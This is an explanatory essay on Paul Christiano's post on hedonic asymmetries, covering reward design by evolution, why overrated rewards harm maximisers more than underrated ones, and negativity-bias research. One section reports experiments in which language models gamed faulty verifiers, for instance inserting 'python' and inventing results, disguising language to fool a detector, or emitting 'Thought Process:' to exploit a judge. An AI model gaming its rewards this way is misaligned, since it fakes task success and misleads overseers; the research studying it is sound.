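# Paul Christiano's "Hedonic asymmetries": why good experiences may be harder to create than bad ones

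## What the post claims

On 26 January 2020, Paul Christiano published *Hedonic asymmetries*, a short post on why very good experiences seem harder to create than very bad ones. It appeared on his blog, The sideways view, with an automatic copy on the forum LessWrong. Christiano has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Berkeley, and he was working at OpenAI on aligning artificial intelligence with human values when he appeared on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

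His answer uses ideas from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a score. Suppose someone has just moved to a town and has to find lunch every day without a list of right answers. They try a noodle bar, like it and go back, then try the place by the station, get ill and stay away. In the formal version, the learner, or agent, receives a number called the reward after each action. According to the Gureckis Lab's teaching notes, *Intro to RL*, positive values mark situations that are relatively good, while low or negative ones work as punishments. A negative reward is called a penalty. The agent's one aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, so it may accept the small penalty of a walk through the rain to get the noodles. Many versions count later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones, and the agent then maximises the sum $r_0 + \gamma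 r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, with $\gamma$ a little below one.

That sum doesn't require anyone to feel anything. A simple program can receive enormous rewards and, as far as anyone can tell, feel no pleasure. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, and it may or may not rise and fall with reward. People who study reinforcement learning often compare reward to pleasure and pain, and Christiano moves from one to the other without comment. He may be right to, at least for animals, but he is assuming the link.

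An engineer chooses the rewards for a program. For an animal natural selection does that job, in the loose sense that animals with badly set rewards leave fewer descendants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the idea into a definition. Fix a type of learner, a range of environments, and a fitness function $F$ that scores the learner's whole history $h$. For animals, fitness is success in leaving descendants. The best reward function is then

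$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}[F(h)],$$

the one whose learner reaches the highest fitness on average across those environments. The learner has only $r$ to go by. It never sees $F$.

What an agent is rewarded for can differ from what raises its fitness, even in a toy world. Singh and colleagues put an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave a penalty of 0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and only 0.01 for being hungry without thirst, although drinking added nothing to fitness directly. Every function that beat the best of those based on hunger alone also penalised thirst in this way. Some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent stayed well watered but did poorly on fitness, a small example of the problem that concerns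 Christiano. A later simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), uses no central search. Its agents inherit a reward function from a parent, learn from it, pass mutated copies to their children, and die of age or hunger.

### From the puzzle to the conclusion

Christiano starts with the claim that a really good outcome for humanity is hard to imagine. People get bored, and even when they do not, they dislike the idea of joy without variety. Joyful experiences also seem good only if they are "real and meaningful", which he admits is hard to define. Really bad outcomes do not have these problems, because agony can be terrible without being varied or authentic.

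Christiano accepts two explanations that others had already given. One is that the worst things that can quickly happen to an animal hurt it much more than the best things help it. The other is that it is easy to kill or maim an animal and hard to make things go well for it, so a random experience is more likely to be bad than good.

The essay *Why would evolution favor more bad* illustrates the first explanation with food. One meal does an animal a little good and guarantees nothing, whereas being eaten is a heavy loss. The essay also points to a difficulty: outcomes are good or bad relative to some default, or zero point, that counts as neither. If a snake may or may not bite, the gain from escaping the bite exactly equals the loss from being bitten. The bite seems disastrous and the escape trivial only because "not bitten" is already the zero point. The explanation is therefore incomplete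 until somebody says why the zero point sits there. It is also not obvious that sudden gains are always small. A male that wins a large harem may gain about as many descendants as he would have lost by dying, and males of many species do risk death for one.

Christiano's own explanation, which he thinks is at least as important as the other two, concerns mistakes in reward. Suppose a designer builds an agent to achieve some goal and gets the rewards slightly wrong. A pessimistic error gives an outcome less reward than it deserves, while an optimistic error gives it more, for example by failing to penalise something bad. He considers pessimistic errors minor, because the agent only avoids some behaviour it could have done without, and optimistic errors "catastrophic", because the agent seeks out whatever is over-rewarded.

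The post treats natural selection as the designer. A loophole is a behaviour that earns high reward, or escapes a penalty, without achieving what the reward was meant to promote. Animals that found loopholes in their own pleasures and kept using them left fewer descendants, so over a very long time selection closed the loopholes. On this account, boredom and the aversion to meaningless pleasures are general-purpose safeguards that make it harder to stumble on an easy source of bliss and stay there. Pain needed no such safeguards, because an animal that found a strange new way to suffer would simply avoid it. There was therefore little selection pressure for suffering to work sensibly in unfamiliar conditions. As a result, anyone trying to create a lasting and very good state has to overcome all of these safeguards, which do not hinder a torturer.

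Christiano still calls his conclusion "a relatively optimistic view". He thinks the safeguards make good worlds difficult but not impossible to create, because selection only had to stop our ancestors from finding loopholes, and we are much more capable than they were. He allows that evolution may have found a solution that holds universally, in which case nobody could ever create outcomes as good as the worst ones are bad, but he thinks this is unlikely. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* responds to a bolder view, that the best possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering should be equally intense and that future beings need not share the asymmetries of biological ones. Christiano gives a reason to think the present gap is an accident of our history, but he leaves its eventual size open and never argues for exact equality.

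### Intensity, totals and difficulty

It is easy to read more into the post than is there, because three different claims about pleasure and pain tend to travel together:

- (a) the worst feelings are more intense than the best;
- (b) pain exceeds pleasure in total;
- (c) very good outcomes are harder to create than very bad ones.

Christiano argues for (c). The other claims do not follow from it or from each other. Extreme pain might be far more intense than any pleasure but so rare that total pleasure exceeds total pain, a possibility that *Why would evolution favor more bad* takes seriously. Alternatively, pains might be mild but very common.

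Knutsson (2017) replies to the philosopher Carl Shulman, who had suggested that machines could produce pleasure and pain with equal energy efficiency. Knutsson points out that the machine producing the largest sum of pleasure need not produce the most intense pleasure, since it might do better by producing a great deal of milder pleasure. He also notes that a pain machine might be easier to build even if both kinds were equally efficient, which is close to what Christiano has in mind. Knutsson doubts, too, that it makes sense yet to compare amounts of pleasure and pain. He asks whether a joule could produce more units of fear or of pride, which can't be answered until someone defines a unit of each.

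If selection put obstacles in the way of extreme pleasure and few in the way of extreme pain, we would expect the worst feelings of present-day animals to be more intense than their best. This does not establish whether total suffering exceeds total pleasure, because totals also depend on how often each feeling occurs, how long it lasts and how many creatures have it, and Christiano estimates none of these. He does not discuss the suffering of wild animals or the welfare of AI systems. He uses a reinforcement-learning agent as a model for thinking about evolution and does not consider whether such an agent could feel anything. Exploration, in which an agent tries actions whose rewards it does not yet know, comes up only in the readers' comments.

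### Whether the puzzle is real

All of this assumes there is an asymmetry to explain. Psychologists have written a lot about something like it, and most of them trace it to Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001). *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* argues that when good and bad are present in equal measure, the bad has larger, more consistent, more multifaceted or more lasting effects. The paper's evolutionary reason is that ignoring danger even once may leave a person maimed or dead, while someone who misses an opportunity may regret it. This resembles the first explanation Christiano takes from others.

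The evidence comes from many areas of psychology. In a 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, lottery winners reported no greater happiness about a year after the win than people to whom nothing remarkable had happened, whereas people paralysed in an accident rated themselves significantly less happy. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine gaining or losing the same sum of money, the loss brought more distress than the gain brought joy. Sheldon, Ryan and Reis found that a bad day lowered well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. Baumeister and colleagues add that the concept of trauma has no true opposite, since psychologists have no word for a single positive event that affects a person for years.

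Baumeister and colleagues expect that many good events can outweigh one bad event, so they don't take the greater strength of bad events to show that life is bad on balance. In a later interview, the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of them said that several researchers had looked for genuine exceptions to this greater strength since the 2001 review, and that these "never seem to materialise".

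Jennifer Corns, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, argues in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018) that exceptions are missing because the principle is too ill-formed for any result to count against it. "Strength" in the 2001 review covers more than a dozen measures, including how well people remember a thing, how long they take to process it, how it affects their mood and how well it predicts the length of a marriage. Some of these measures conflict, with longer processing of bad information counted as a sign of its strength in one place and faster processing in another.

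"Good" and "bad" are similarly hard to apply. A colleague's frank comments on a draft are both unpleasant and useful, so it is hard to say whether they count as good or bad. The principle also requires the good and bad things to be equal in size, since otherwise a bigger cause is just having a bigger effect. But Corns observes that with so many measures available, one can always take a bigger effect as a sign of a bigger cause.

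She then offers other explanations for the findings. A person's lies may count for more than their kindness because lying tells us more about them. If so, "brilliant" should sometimes outweigh "clumsy", which a pure negativity bias would not predict. An insult from a partner may count for more than a hug because people expect hugs from a partner. Trauma may have lasting effects because it is momentous, and she thinks epiphanies and revelations are plausible opposites that psychologists have neglected. Her criticism does not rule out some narrower hypotheses, for instance that unpleasant states take up more attention than pleasant ones, or that people remember events better when they judge them to be bad. She endorses none of these, and each would need its own test.

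Her objection mainly weakens the breadth of the 2001 claim. It applies less to the money experiment, where the sums are equal and the only measure is how people say they would feel, though imagined losses are not the same as real ones. Christiano's puzzle requires that attempts to create lasting, intense happiness meet obstacles that attempts to create lasting, intense misery do not. It does not require a bad event to have a stronger effect than a good one of the same size. Of the findings in the review, the lottery study comes closest to what the puzzle requires, but it is also the study where Baumeister and colleagues concede that nobody can show the two events to be comparable in magnitude. Expectation alone would not explain the asymmetry either. If unexpected events carry more feeling, steady joy and steady misery should both fade as people come to expect them.

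Some readers rejected the puzzle's premise. One commenter held that joy is just as good without variety. In this commenter's view, most people know joy only from rare peaks, don't understand what caused them, and wrongly credit variety. Another would happily feel joy all the time and saw no need for it to be real or meaningful, since pleasure has its own meaning. This commenter suggested that Christiano's happiest moments may have happened to be meaningful, leading him to think happiness and meaning were inseparable. *The reified referent*, an essay on the ethics of variety, makes the related argument that if a world of varied joys and a world of repeated ones contain beings who are equally well off at every moment, the varied world can be better only from the standpoint of an onlooker who lives in neither.

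These objections apply to two of Christiano's three observations, that people dislike unvaried joy and that they want joy to be real. Both are judgements people make about a happy life from outside it. Christiano could grant that these judgements are mistaken, since he suspects that the aversion to meaningless pleasure evolved for reasons unrelated to its value. Boredom is harder to dismiss, because it changes how the experience feels to the person having it. Even the commenter who thought unvaried joy just as good added that most people never have it, or do not notice when they do.

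## Why reward set too high does more damage than reward set too low

Most mistakes in an agent's rewards make no difference to what it does. A maximiser takes the action with the highest reward, so a mistake matters only if it changes which action that is. Suppose an agent has a thousand actions to choose from. The best is truly worth 10 to its designer, the next best is worth 9, and the others are worth less, some of them less than nothing. With correct rewards the agent takes the best action every time. Now suppose the designer gets a single reward wrong:

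- An ordinary action worth 3 carries a reward of −100. The agent would never have taken it anyway, so the mistake costs nothing.
- The best action carries a reward of −100. The agent takes the next best instead, and the designer loses 1.
- An action truly worth −2 carries a reward of 50. The agent takes it every time, and the designer loses 12 every time.

The optimistic error does by far the most damage, even though it is off by only 52 points and the pessimistic errors are off by 103 and 110. Making the pessimistic errors bigger would change nothing, because an agent that already avoids an action completely can't avoid it further. A single pessimistic error can therefore make the agent lose at most the gap between the best action and the second best, while a single optimistic error can make it lose as much as the gap between the best action and the worst.

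A missing penalty does the same harm as an inflated reward. Suppose an action brings an immediate benefit of 15 and then an injury worth −40, but the injury doesn't hurt. The agent receives a reward of 15 and chooses the action over an alternative worth 10. The action is really worth −25, so each such choice leaves the designer 35 worse off.

Christiano adds that optimistic errors can ruin an agent even if they are "extremely rare initially". Suppose each of the thousand rewards independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being badly wrong. If the wrong rewards are all too low, they matter only when one falls on the best action, so 999 agents in 1,000 are unaffected. If they are all too high, and large enough to beat 10, a single error on almost any action is enough to mislead the agent, and about 63% of agents will have at least one. The size of the error still matters, since the agent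 would have ignored the action worth −2 if its reward had been 8.

### A theorem about proxies

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a general result of this kind. Take any set of choices $\mathcal{X}$, a function $f$ that gives the true value of each choice, and a proxy $\hat{f}$ that the decision-maker maximises instead. In Christiano's case $f$ is the designer's goal and $\hat{f}$ is the reward. Write $x^*$ for the truly best choice and $\hat{x}^*$ for the choice with the highest proxy score. Then

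$$f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}^*) \le \inf_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat{f}(x)] \Big) + \sup_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \Big( \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \Big).$$

The left side is the loss from following the proxy. On the right, "inf" (infimum) means roughly the smallest value over all the choices, and "sup" (supremum) means roughly the largest.

The infimum term is the smallest value, across all choices, of how far a choice falls short of the best plus how much the proxy underrates it. One good choice with a fair score is enough to make this term small, even if the proxy badly underrates everything else. The supremum term is the largest overrating of any choice, so it is small only if the proxy overrates nothing by much.

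| Mistake | Infimum term | Supremum term | Bound | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action scored at −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action scored at −100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action worth −2 scored at 50 | −40 | 52 | 12 | 12 |

The −40 arises because $f(x)$ cancels inside the infimum, leaving the best true value minus the highest score, or 10 − 50. The bound equals the loss in these three cases, but in general it is only an upper limit. For example, when the action worth −2 has a score of 8, the bound is 10 and the loss is zero.

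Buckman and colleagues also give a reason to expect losses near the limit in practice. Most real tasks have an enormous number of bad strategies, many mediocre ones and a few good ones, so a large overestimate will probably be of a bad one. They propose lowering each strategy's estimated value according to how uncertain it is. At full strength, this removes the supremum term from their guarantee but doubles the part of the infimum term that comes from uncertainty. The best amount of pessimism is usually between none and full strength.

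### Turning the argument round

One commenter on Christiano's post thought the argument must fail in a symmetric world, where rewards and penalties follow the same pattern, and tried reversing it. In the reversed version, optimistic errors are harmless as long as the overrated behaviours are rare and not too bad, but pessimistic errors are catastrophic because the agent will do anything to avoid a mistaken penalty, even give up something very good.

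Christiano replied that the first half of this is wrong, because the agent will seek out an overrated behaviour however rare it is, and so miss the states that really are good.

He is right, as an example from a symmetric world shows. Suppose the actions are worth every whole number from −10 to 10, and each reward matches the action's worth except for one mistake. If the action worth −2 gets a reward of 50, the agent takes it instead of the action worth 10, and the designer loses 12. If the action worth 2 gets a reward of −50, the designer loses nothing, because the agent still takes the action worth 10. The asymmetry comes from the agent, which goes for the highest reward and ignores the lowest. The reversed argument would hold for an agent that minimised reward. The commenter had partly seen this, and suggested that there might be a built-in asymmetry between reward and punishment for maximisers.

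The same commenter also doubted that optimism would matter to a maximiser if it just means adding a constant to every reward. This is correct if the agent can't affect how many rewards it gets. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change which action is best. In the theorem, the infimum term falls by 100, the supremum term rises by 100, and the two changes cancel. So a reward can be too high only by comparison with the other rewards. But if the agent can affect how long it stays alive, a bonus for every moment alive gives it a new reason to stay alive. Whether adding a constant would turn pains into pleasures is a separate question.

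Pessimistic errors can also do serious damage if good options are scarce. If the next best action were worth −5 instead of 9, an agent that mistakenly penalised the best one would lose 15, more than it lost through the optimistic error. Christiano allows for this by calling pessimistic errors minor only when the penalised behaviours are fairly rare and are not the only way to a good outcome. Another reader thought that which error is worse depends on how outcomes are distributed. Optimism is more dangerous when there are many ways to win and a few disasters, but when there are many small wins and a few large ones, a pessimistic agent may pass up the large ones while avoiding trivial losses.

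Setting reward too low does an animal little harm in some cases and great harm in others. A grazing animal has many acceptable meals and loses little by disliking one plant, but an animal that found mating unbearable would leave no descendants, however well it ate. Selection must therefore also have removed some pessimistic errors. Christiano's argument requires only that they were fewer than the optimistic ones, or that most of them did little harm.

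### Mistaken rewards and mistaken guesses

Reinforcement-learning theory often recommends optimism, which means choosing the option whose best plausible value is highest. This advice doesn't contradict the claim that reward set too high does more damage than reward set too low, because it concerns a different kind of mistake.

When a learner is exploring, guessing too low about how good something is does more lasting harm than guessing too high, because nothing prompts the learner to test the low guess. A newcomer to a town who expects too much of a noodle bar will eat a poor lunch there and lower their opinion, but one who expects too little may walk past it for years and never find out.

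Now suppose the noodles taste wonderful and slowly poison whoever eats them. Every visit confirms the newcomer's high opinion. The guess matches the reward perfectly, but the reward itself is wrong, and the newcomer has no other signal to check it against. In animals, only natural selection can correct this kind of error.

The learners that Buckman and colleagues study have to choose a strategy from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out, so their overestimates go uncorrected and pessimism suits them. Buckman and colleagues accept optimism as the right principle for exploring, where acting on a mistake exposes it.

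One of Christiano's readers suspected that his asymmetry was really about exploration. In the reader's view, optimistic errors are the ones that keep an agent on a single poor strategy, and an agent that explored more would leave it. The reader added that some pleasant feelings, such as curiosity and excitement, encourage people to explore. But while more exploration corrects a mistaken guess, it doesn't correct a mistaken reward, and it may make matters worse because an agent that tries more things has more chances to find a loophole.

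### Learners that change gradually

The agent so far knows all its rewards and goes straight to the highest. Real learners drift towards what has paid off, and this changes which errors matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. The model gives each possible output a probability, and training raises the probability of outputs that earn more than the current average. In the simplest case, the internal score that determines the probability of an output $y$ grows at the rate

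$$\pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y) - V_t\big),$$

where $\pi_t(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V_t$ the average reward at that moment. An output therefore needs an above-average reward to gain ground, and it gains slowly if the model hardly ever produces it.

Reward errors can be harmful, benign or beneficial. The obvious harmful error gives a bad output more reward than the best one. A subtler error gives a bad output a middling reward. If the model often produces that output at the start, training can stall there for a long time, even though the best output still has the highest reward. This error wouldn't affect a perfect maximiser, so gradual learning makes some errors that set reward too high more harmful.

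One type of benign error directly supports Christiano's claim. If an output's mistaken reward is below the average reward at the start of training, the output generally gains no probability, because the average only rises from there. Most large pessimistic errors are of this type. The exception is an error on the best output, as in the worked example.

Setting a reward too low can even help. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1. With these correct rewards, the learner came to favor the mediocre output and stagnated. When they wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, the learner moved straight to the best. They proved that this kind of error can save any amount of training time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

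Something similar happened in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half marks for meeting only one could lead the model to learn just the easier one, while all-or-nothing marking could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work.

Another type of benign error counts against Christiano's remark about rarity. If the outputs with wrong rewards are improbable enough at the start, the learner ends up almost where correct rewards would have taken it. This guarantee covers only a limited training time, and a longer time requires the outputs to be much less probable at the start. In the simplest case, they must be about 22,000 times less probable for each extra unit of time. The proofs also assume a very simple model that answers a single prompt and receives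 exact information about how to improve.

The point still applies loosely to animals. A perfect maximiser is certain to find the one catastrophic loophole in its reward, but an animal that learns gradually and has a short life may die before finding it. In that case the loophole has had no effect for selection to act on, so it remains in any descendants, including those better able to find it.

### Experiments with faulty rewards

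Researchers have tested the asymmetry most directly with rewards that can be wrong in only two ways. A false positive is an optimistic error that rewards a failure, and a false negative is a pessimistic error that withholds reward from a success.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents to follow written instructions in three game worlds, with rewards from a model that judged how well their behaviour matched the text. The agents earned rewards all over the game map, and in one game for falling off cliffs. Two versions of these agents scored 41% and 49% below an agent rewarded for finding new things. The model both withheld deserved rewards and gave undeserved ones, so the researchers also tested the two errors separately by introducing each into a perfect reward. Scattering small undeserved rewards did more harm than removing some of the deserved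 ones.

The comparison was not quite even, because the undeserved rewards covered a percentage of the whole map, which is probably many more places than the same percentage of the goals. Huang and colleagues also concede that their tasks, where real rewards were extremely scarce, may exaggerate the harm from undeserved rewards.

More recent experiments train language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a verifier checks each answer and gives it 1 or 0. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on long sums and built specific faults into the verifier. An extreme fault rejected every answer written in English, so almost no correct answer was rewarded at first. Even this only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repetitive English words that made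 the language detector misidentify their language.

False positives did lasting damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy was 85.6% with a correct verifier, but levelled off at 64.3% when the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote a scrap of code and made up the result instead of adding the word to a normal answer. Over time, it lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

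Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers caused collapse. Rarer phrases of that kind faded out during training and did no harm, which again limits the claim that even very rare errors are catastrophic. Rarer phrases that tended to appear in right answers spread along with those answers and held accuracy down. The candidate phrases all appeared in 5% to 15% of answers at the start, so the experiments provide little evidence about a loophole that a learner would hit once in a million tries.

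The overall error rate did not reliably predict the damage. A verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer did less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, even though the second made fewer mistakes at first. The team also found a harmful kind of pessimistic error, in which a verifier rejects every answer in a whole subject and the model can learn nothing there. Christiano excluded this case, where the penalised behaviour is the only way to a good outcome.

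When errors are random, most of the asymmetry disappears. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming tasks with verifiers whose false-negative and false-positive rates added up to 70%. According to figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model reached 16.0% accuracy when most of that total came from false negatives and 14.6% when most of it came from false positives. With a clean verifier, it reached 20.8%.

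This is because correct programs still earn more on average than incorrect ones. If the whole 70% were false negatives, a correct program would average 0.3 and an incorrect one 0. If it were all false positives, the averages would be 1 and 0.7. The gap is 0.3 in both cases and in any mixture of the two. Random false positives raise the average reward for all wrong answers equally, much as a uniform shift raises all rewards, so no particular wrong answer is worth seeking out. Rad and colleagues show in a mathematical model that such noise slows learning without changing where it ends, provided that the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

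In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) likewise found a loss of only about two percentage points when they inverted the results for 30% of groups of answers. They drew the errors afresh each time a task came up, so there was no persistent error to exploit. They also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but concluded that they could not tell from their design which kind is worse in general.

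Christiano's argument is about lasting errors, where the same behaviour gets the same undeserved reward each time. Gupta and Joshi reach much the same view of verifiers, arguing that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it. In one study they cover, a language model acting as judge gave undeserved reward to answers with certain opening phrases. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". They also warn that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

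But lasting false positives don't always take over. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined ordinary programming tests that missed some wrong programs. The share of wrong programs that slipped through stayed flat or fell during training, even in a run twice as long. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers a likely reason. It found that tricks that worked on many prompts grew more than tricks that worked on few, because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one affects how it responds to the rest. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. A gap in one programming test helps with only one task, whereas "python" worked on every sum. For an animal, the equivalent of "python" would be a pleasure it could set off anywhere, whatever else it was doing.

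## Boredom, unlimited pain, and whether great happiness can be built

Selection can close individual loopholes in an animal's pleasures, for instance by making a worthless berry taste less sweet. But each loophole takes a suitable mutation and many generations to close, and selection can't have closed loopholes that no ancestor met. Making every pleasure fade with repetition works on both old and new loopholes. In the earlier example, an action truly worth −2 carried a reward of 50 and drew the agent away from an action worth 10. Suppose every reward now halves each time the agent repeats the action without a break. The mistaken reward falls from 50 to 25, 12.5 and then 6.25, so the agent leaves after three rounds, even though nothing has identified the reward as a mistake. The same rule makes the agent leave the best action after one round, but only for the next best, which is worth 9. Fading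 is in effect a pessimistic error applied to every pleasure, and like most pessimistic errors it does little harm, because the agent switches to an action that is nearly as good.

Boredom is a safeguard of this general kind. A distaste for meaningless pleasure could act sooner, because someone can refuse an experience they think is empty before trying it, but this distaste requires a mind that can make such judgements. Christiano gives no separate evidence for either safeguard.

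There is some laboratory evidence that rewards fade. In *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) argue that every reward loses some of its power over behaviour with repetition, which psychologists call habituation. Their animals worked to turn on a light, but slowed down within a session. Fullness can't explain this, because animals don't consume a light. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that lights and other sensory rewards fade quickly, while food and water fade slowly. Christiano's account would predict roughly this pattern, with the pleasures least tied to survival fading fastest. Lloyd and colleagues also describe experiments in which people worked less for a food with repetition, then worked harder again when offered a new one. That may be part of why lasting joy seems to need variety.

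Another feature of habituation fits his account badly. Responses fade less when the stimulus is more intense, and may not fade noticeably when it is very intense. Yet on his account, an animal most needs to tire of huge undeserved pleasures. These experiments also measure how hard animals work for a reward, not how much they enjoy it.

A commenter called Dagon suggested that adaptation corrects both undeserved pleasure and undeserved pain, so neither lasts very long. If pain faded as readily as pleasure, lasting misery would be about as hard to create as lasting joy, and the asymmetry would shrink. But pain often grows with repetition. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, explain that repeated injury is a sign of inadequate protection, so greater sensitivity may be worth its drawbacks. The essay *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing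 arguments* adds that if hunger faded, foraging would stop. It also argues, much as Christiano does, that an animal in chronic pain can often still reproduce, while an animal in chronic bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive.

### Dissatisfaction as a reason to explore

Boredom may have a simpler origin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human values, suggests in *In Praise of Boredom* that evolution may have given us boredom so that we would try new things as well as use what we already know.

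Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether a dissatisfied learner does better than a contented one. Like Singh and colleagues, they separated what the designer wants from what the agent learns from. The agent learned from

$$f = w_1\, r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho).$$

Here $r$ is the reward set by the task, $Q$ is the agent's current estimate of how good the action is, and $\rho$ is an aspiration level chosen by the designer. The second term compares each reward with what the agent expected, and the third compares it with a fixed standard. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration level with which the agent earned the most task reward over its life.

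The main world was a seven-by-seven grid with walls, a few poisonous squares and a few that were hard to leave. Each step on the food square earned the agent 1 point. In one version, the food stayed in place for the agent's whole life of 2,500 steps. In another, the agent lived for 5,000 steps and the food moved to a different corner every 1,250, so the two columns of scores below can't be compared.

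| What the agent learned from | Food stays put | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

A row of four squares illustrates the reason. The agent starts at one end, the food is at the other, and the aspiration level is 0.95. On an empty square, a comparing agent receives −0.95, so it lowers its estimate of that square below zero. Unvisited squares still have an estimate of zero, so the agent prefers them and keeps moving until it reaches the food, where it receives 0.05 and stays. An agent that learns only from the task reward gets 0 on every empty square, so it has no reason to prefer new squares and wanders at random.

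Low rewards also make it easier for an agent to leave when the food moves. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the estimated value of the food square climbs towards 100 for the agent with only the task reward, 5 for the comparing agent, and 1.04 for the agent with both expectation and comparison. After the food has gone, the first agent needs a long time to lower its estimate for the empty square.

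None of this involves a loophole. The comparison term subtracts the same amount from every reward, which would make no difference to an agent that already knew what every square was worth. It helps only because the agent is still learning. In an example from Dubey and colleagues, an agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 receives 0.1 for standing on an empty square and will probably never find the food. The food would have given it 1.1, so its rewards are in the right order. It just hasn't discovered the best one, a mistake that more exploration would correct.

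The expectation term resembles habituation more closely, but it wouldn't stop an agent from exploiting a useless source of reward either. If a useless square gave a reward of 2 and the food gave 1, an agent learning from expectation alone would end up valuing the square twice as highly as the food, because both values shrink by the same proportion. Fading protects an animal only if it continues until something else is more attractive than the original pleasure.

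When Dubey and colleagues treated $f$ as the agent's momentary happiness, the agents that earned the most tended to be moderately unhappy. Very happy agents explored too little, and very unhappy ones also did badly. In a larger world, where eating sent the agent to another square, the comparing agent sometimes came to avoid the food because it disliked where it ended up afterwards. In a simplified version, it took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding expectation prevented this, because getting nothing is a pleasant surprise to an agent that expects something worse. The researchers admit that their definition of happiness is very simple, and the negative numbers depend on where the designer sets the aspiration level.

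So dissatisfaction can be useful even in a world without loopholes. This weakens the case that boredom evolved as a safeguard against loopholes, though it could serve both purposes. Joy would fade in either case, so Christiano's conclusion about how hard joy is to sustain would hold even if boredom evolved for a different reason.

### Pain that can't be switched off

Christiano counts a missing penalty as an optimistic error. He doesn't discuss what this means for pain relief, but it seems to imply that pain should be hard to switch off, since an animal that could switch it off at will could escape the penalty for any injury.

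The writer Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes an accidental test of this idea. Some people with leprosy or diabetes lose their sense of pain and injure themselves without noticing. Researchers spent years developing gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. The researchers then added electric shocks, but some patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing, and turned it back on, even though they knew what it was for.

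Natural pain has no such switch, and having one would be harmful. Nesse and Schulkin report that people born unable to feel pain accumulate damage to their skin and joints and die early. Some of the damage occurs because they don't feel the small discomforts that make other people shift position.

Nesse and Schulkin also give a reason for pain to be excessive that does not depend on animals seeking anything out, which they call the smoke detector principle. If a missed injury does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, an animal does better to react whenever the chance of injury is above 1%. At that threshold, about 99 alarms in 100 are false. An animal built this way will feel a lot of pain that turns out to be unnecessary, even though its pain system is working well.

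In severe danger, however, the body releases endorphins, which reduce pain while the animal has to act. The review *Pain* explains that without such control, pain would disable an animal during an attack. This fits the inference from Christiano's argument, provided that the danger triggers the release and not the animal's wish for comfort.

### Does anything limit pain?

One of Christiano's readers went further and argued that no selection pressure limits suffering when an outcome is really bad. A burn has to hurt enough for the animal to avoid fire. If strong pain and extreme pain are equally effective at making animals avoid it, selection doesn't favour strong pain over extreme pain. It may even favour extreme pain as a safety margin, because some individuals tolerate pain better than others. The reader thought this could explain how torture can feel worse than death, although that feeling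 has no evolutionary benefit.

Another reader objected that pain eventually becomes disabling. At some level, the reader argued, an animal must already be putting all its effort into escaping, and more pain would only get in the way. The reader added that nerves and brains have a limited capacity.

The replies tried to explain why pain strong enough to be disabling might exist anyway. There may be no easy mutation that limits extreme pain without also dulling milder pain. A wild animal that loses a limb will usually die, so how much the injury hurts makes little difference to selection. Human torturers can invent new methods much faster than selection can respond. The objector still couldn't see why a brain would evolve the capacity for far more pain than is useful. One answer was that the parts of the brain that respond to pain may stop working properly before the parts that feel it. An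 unnecessarily wide range of feeling could then persist because nothing selects against it.

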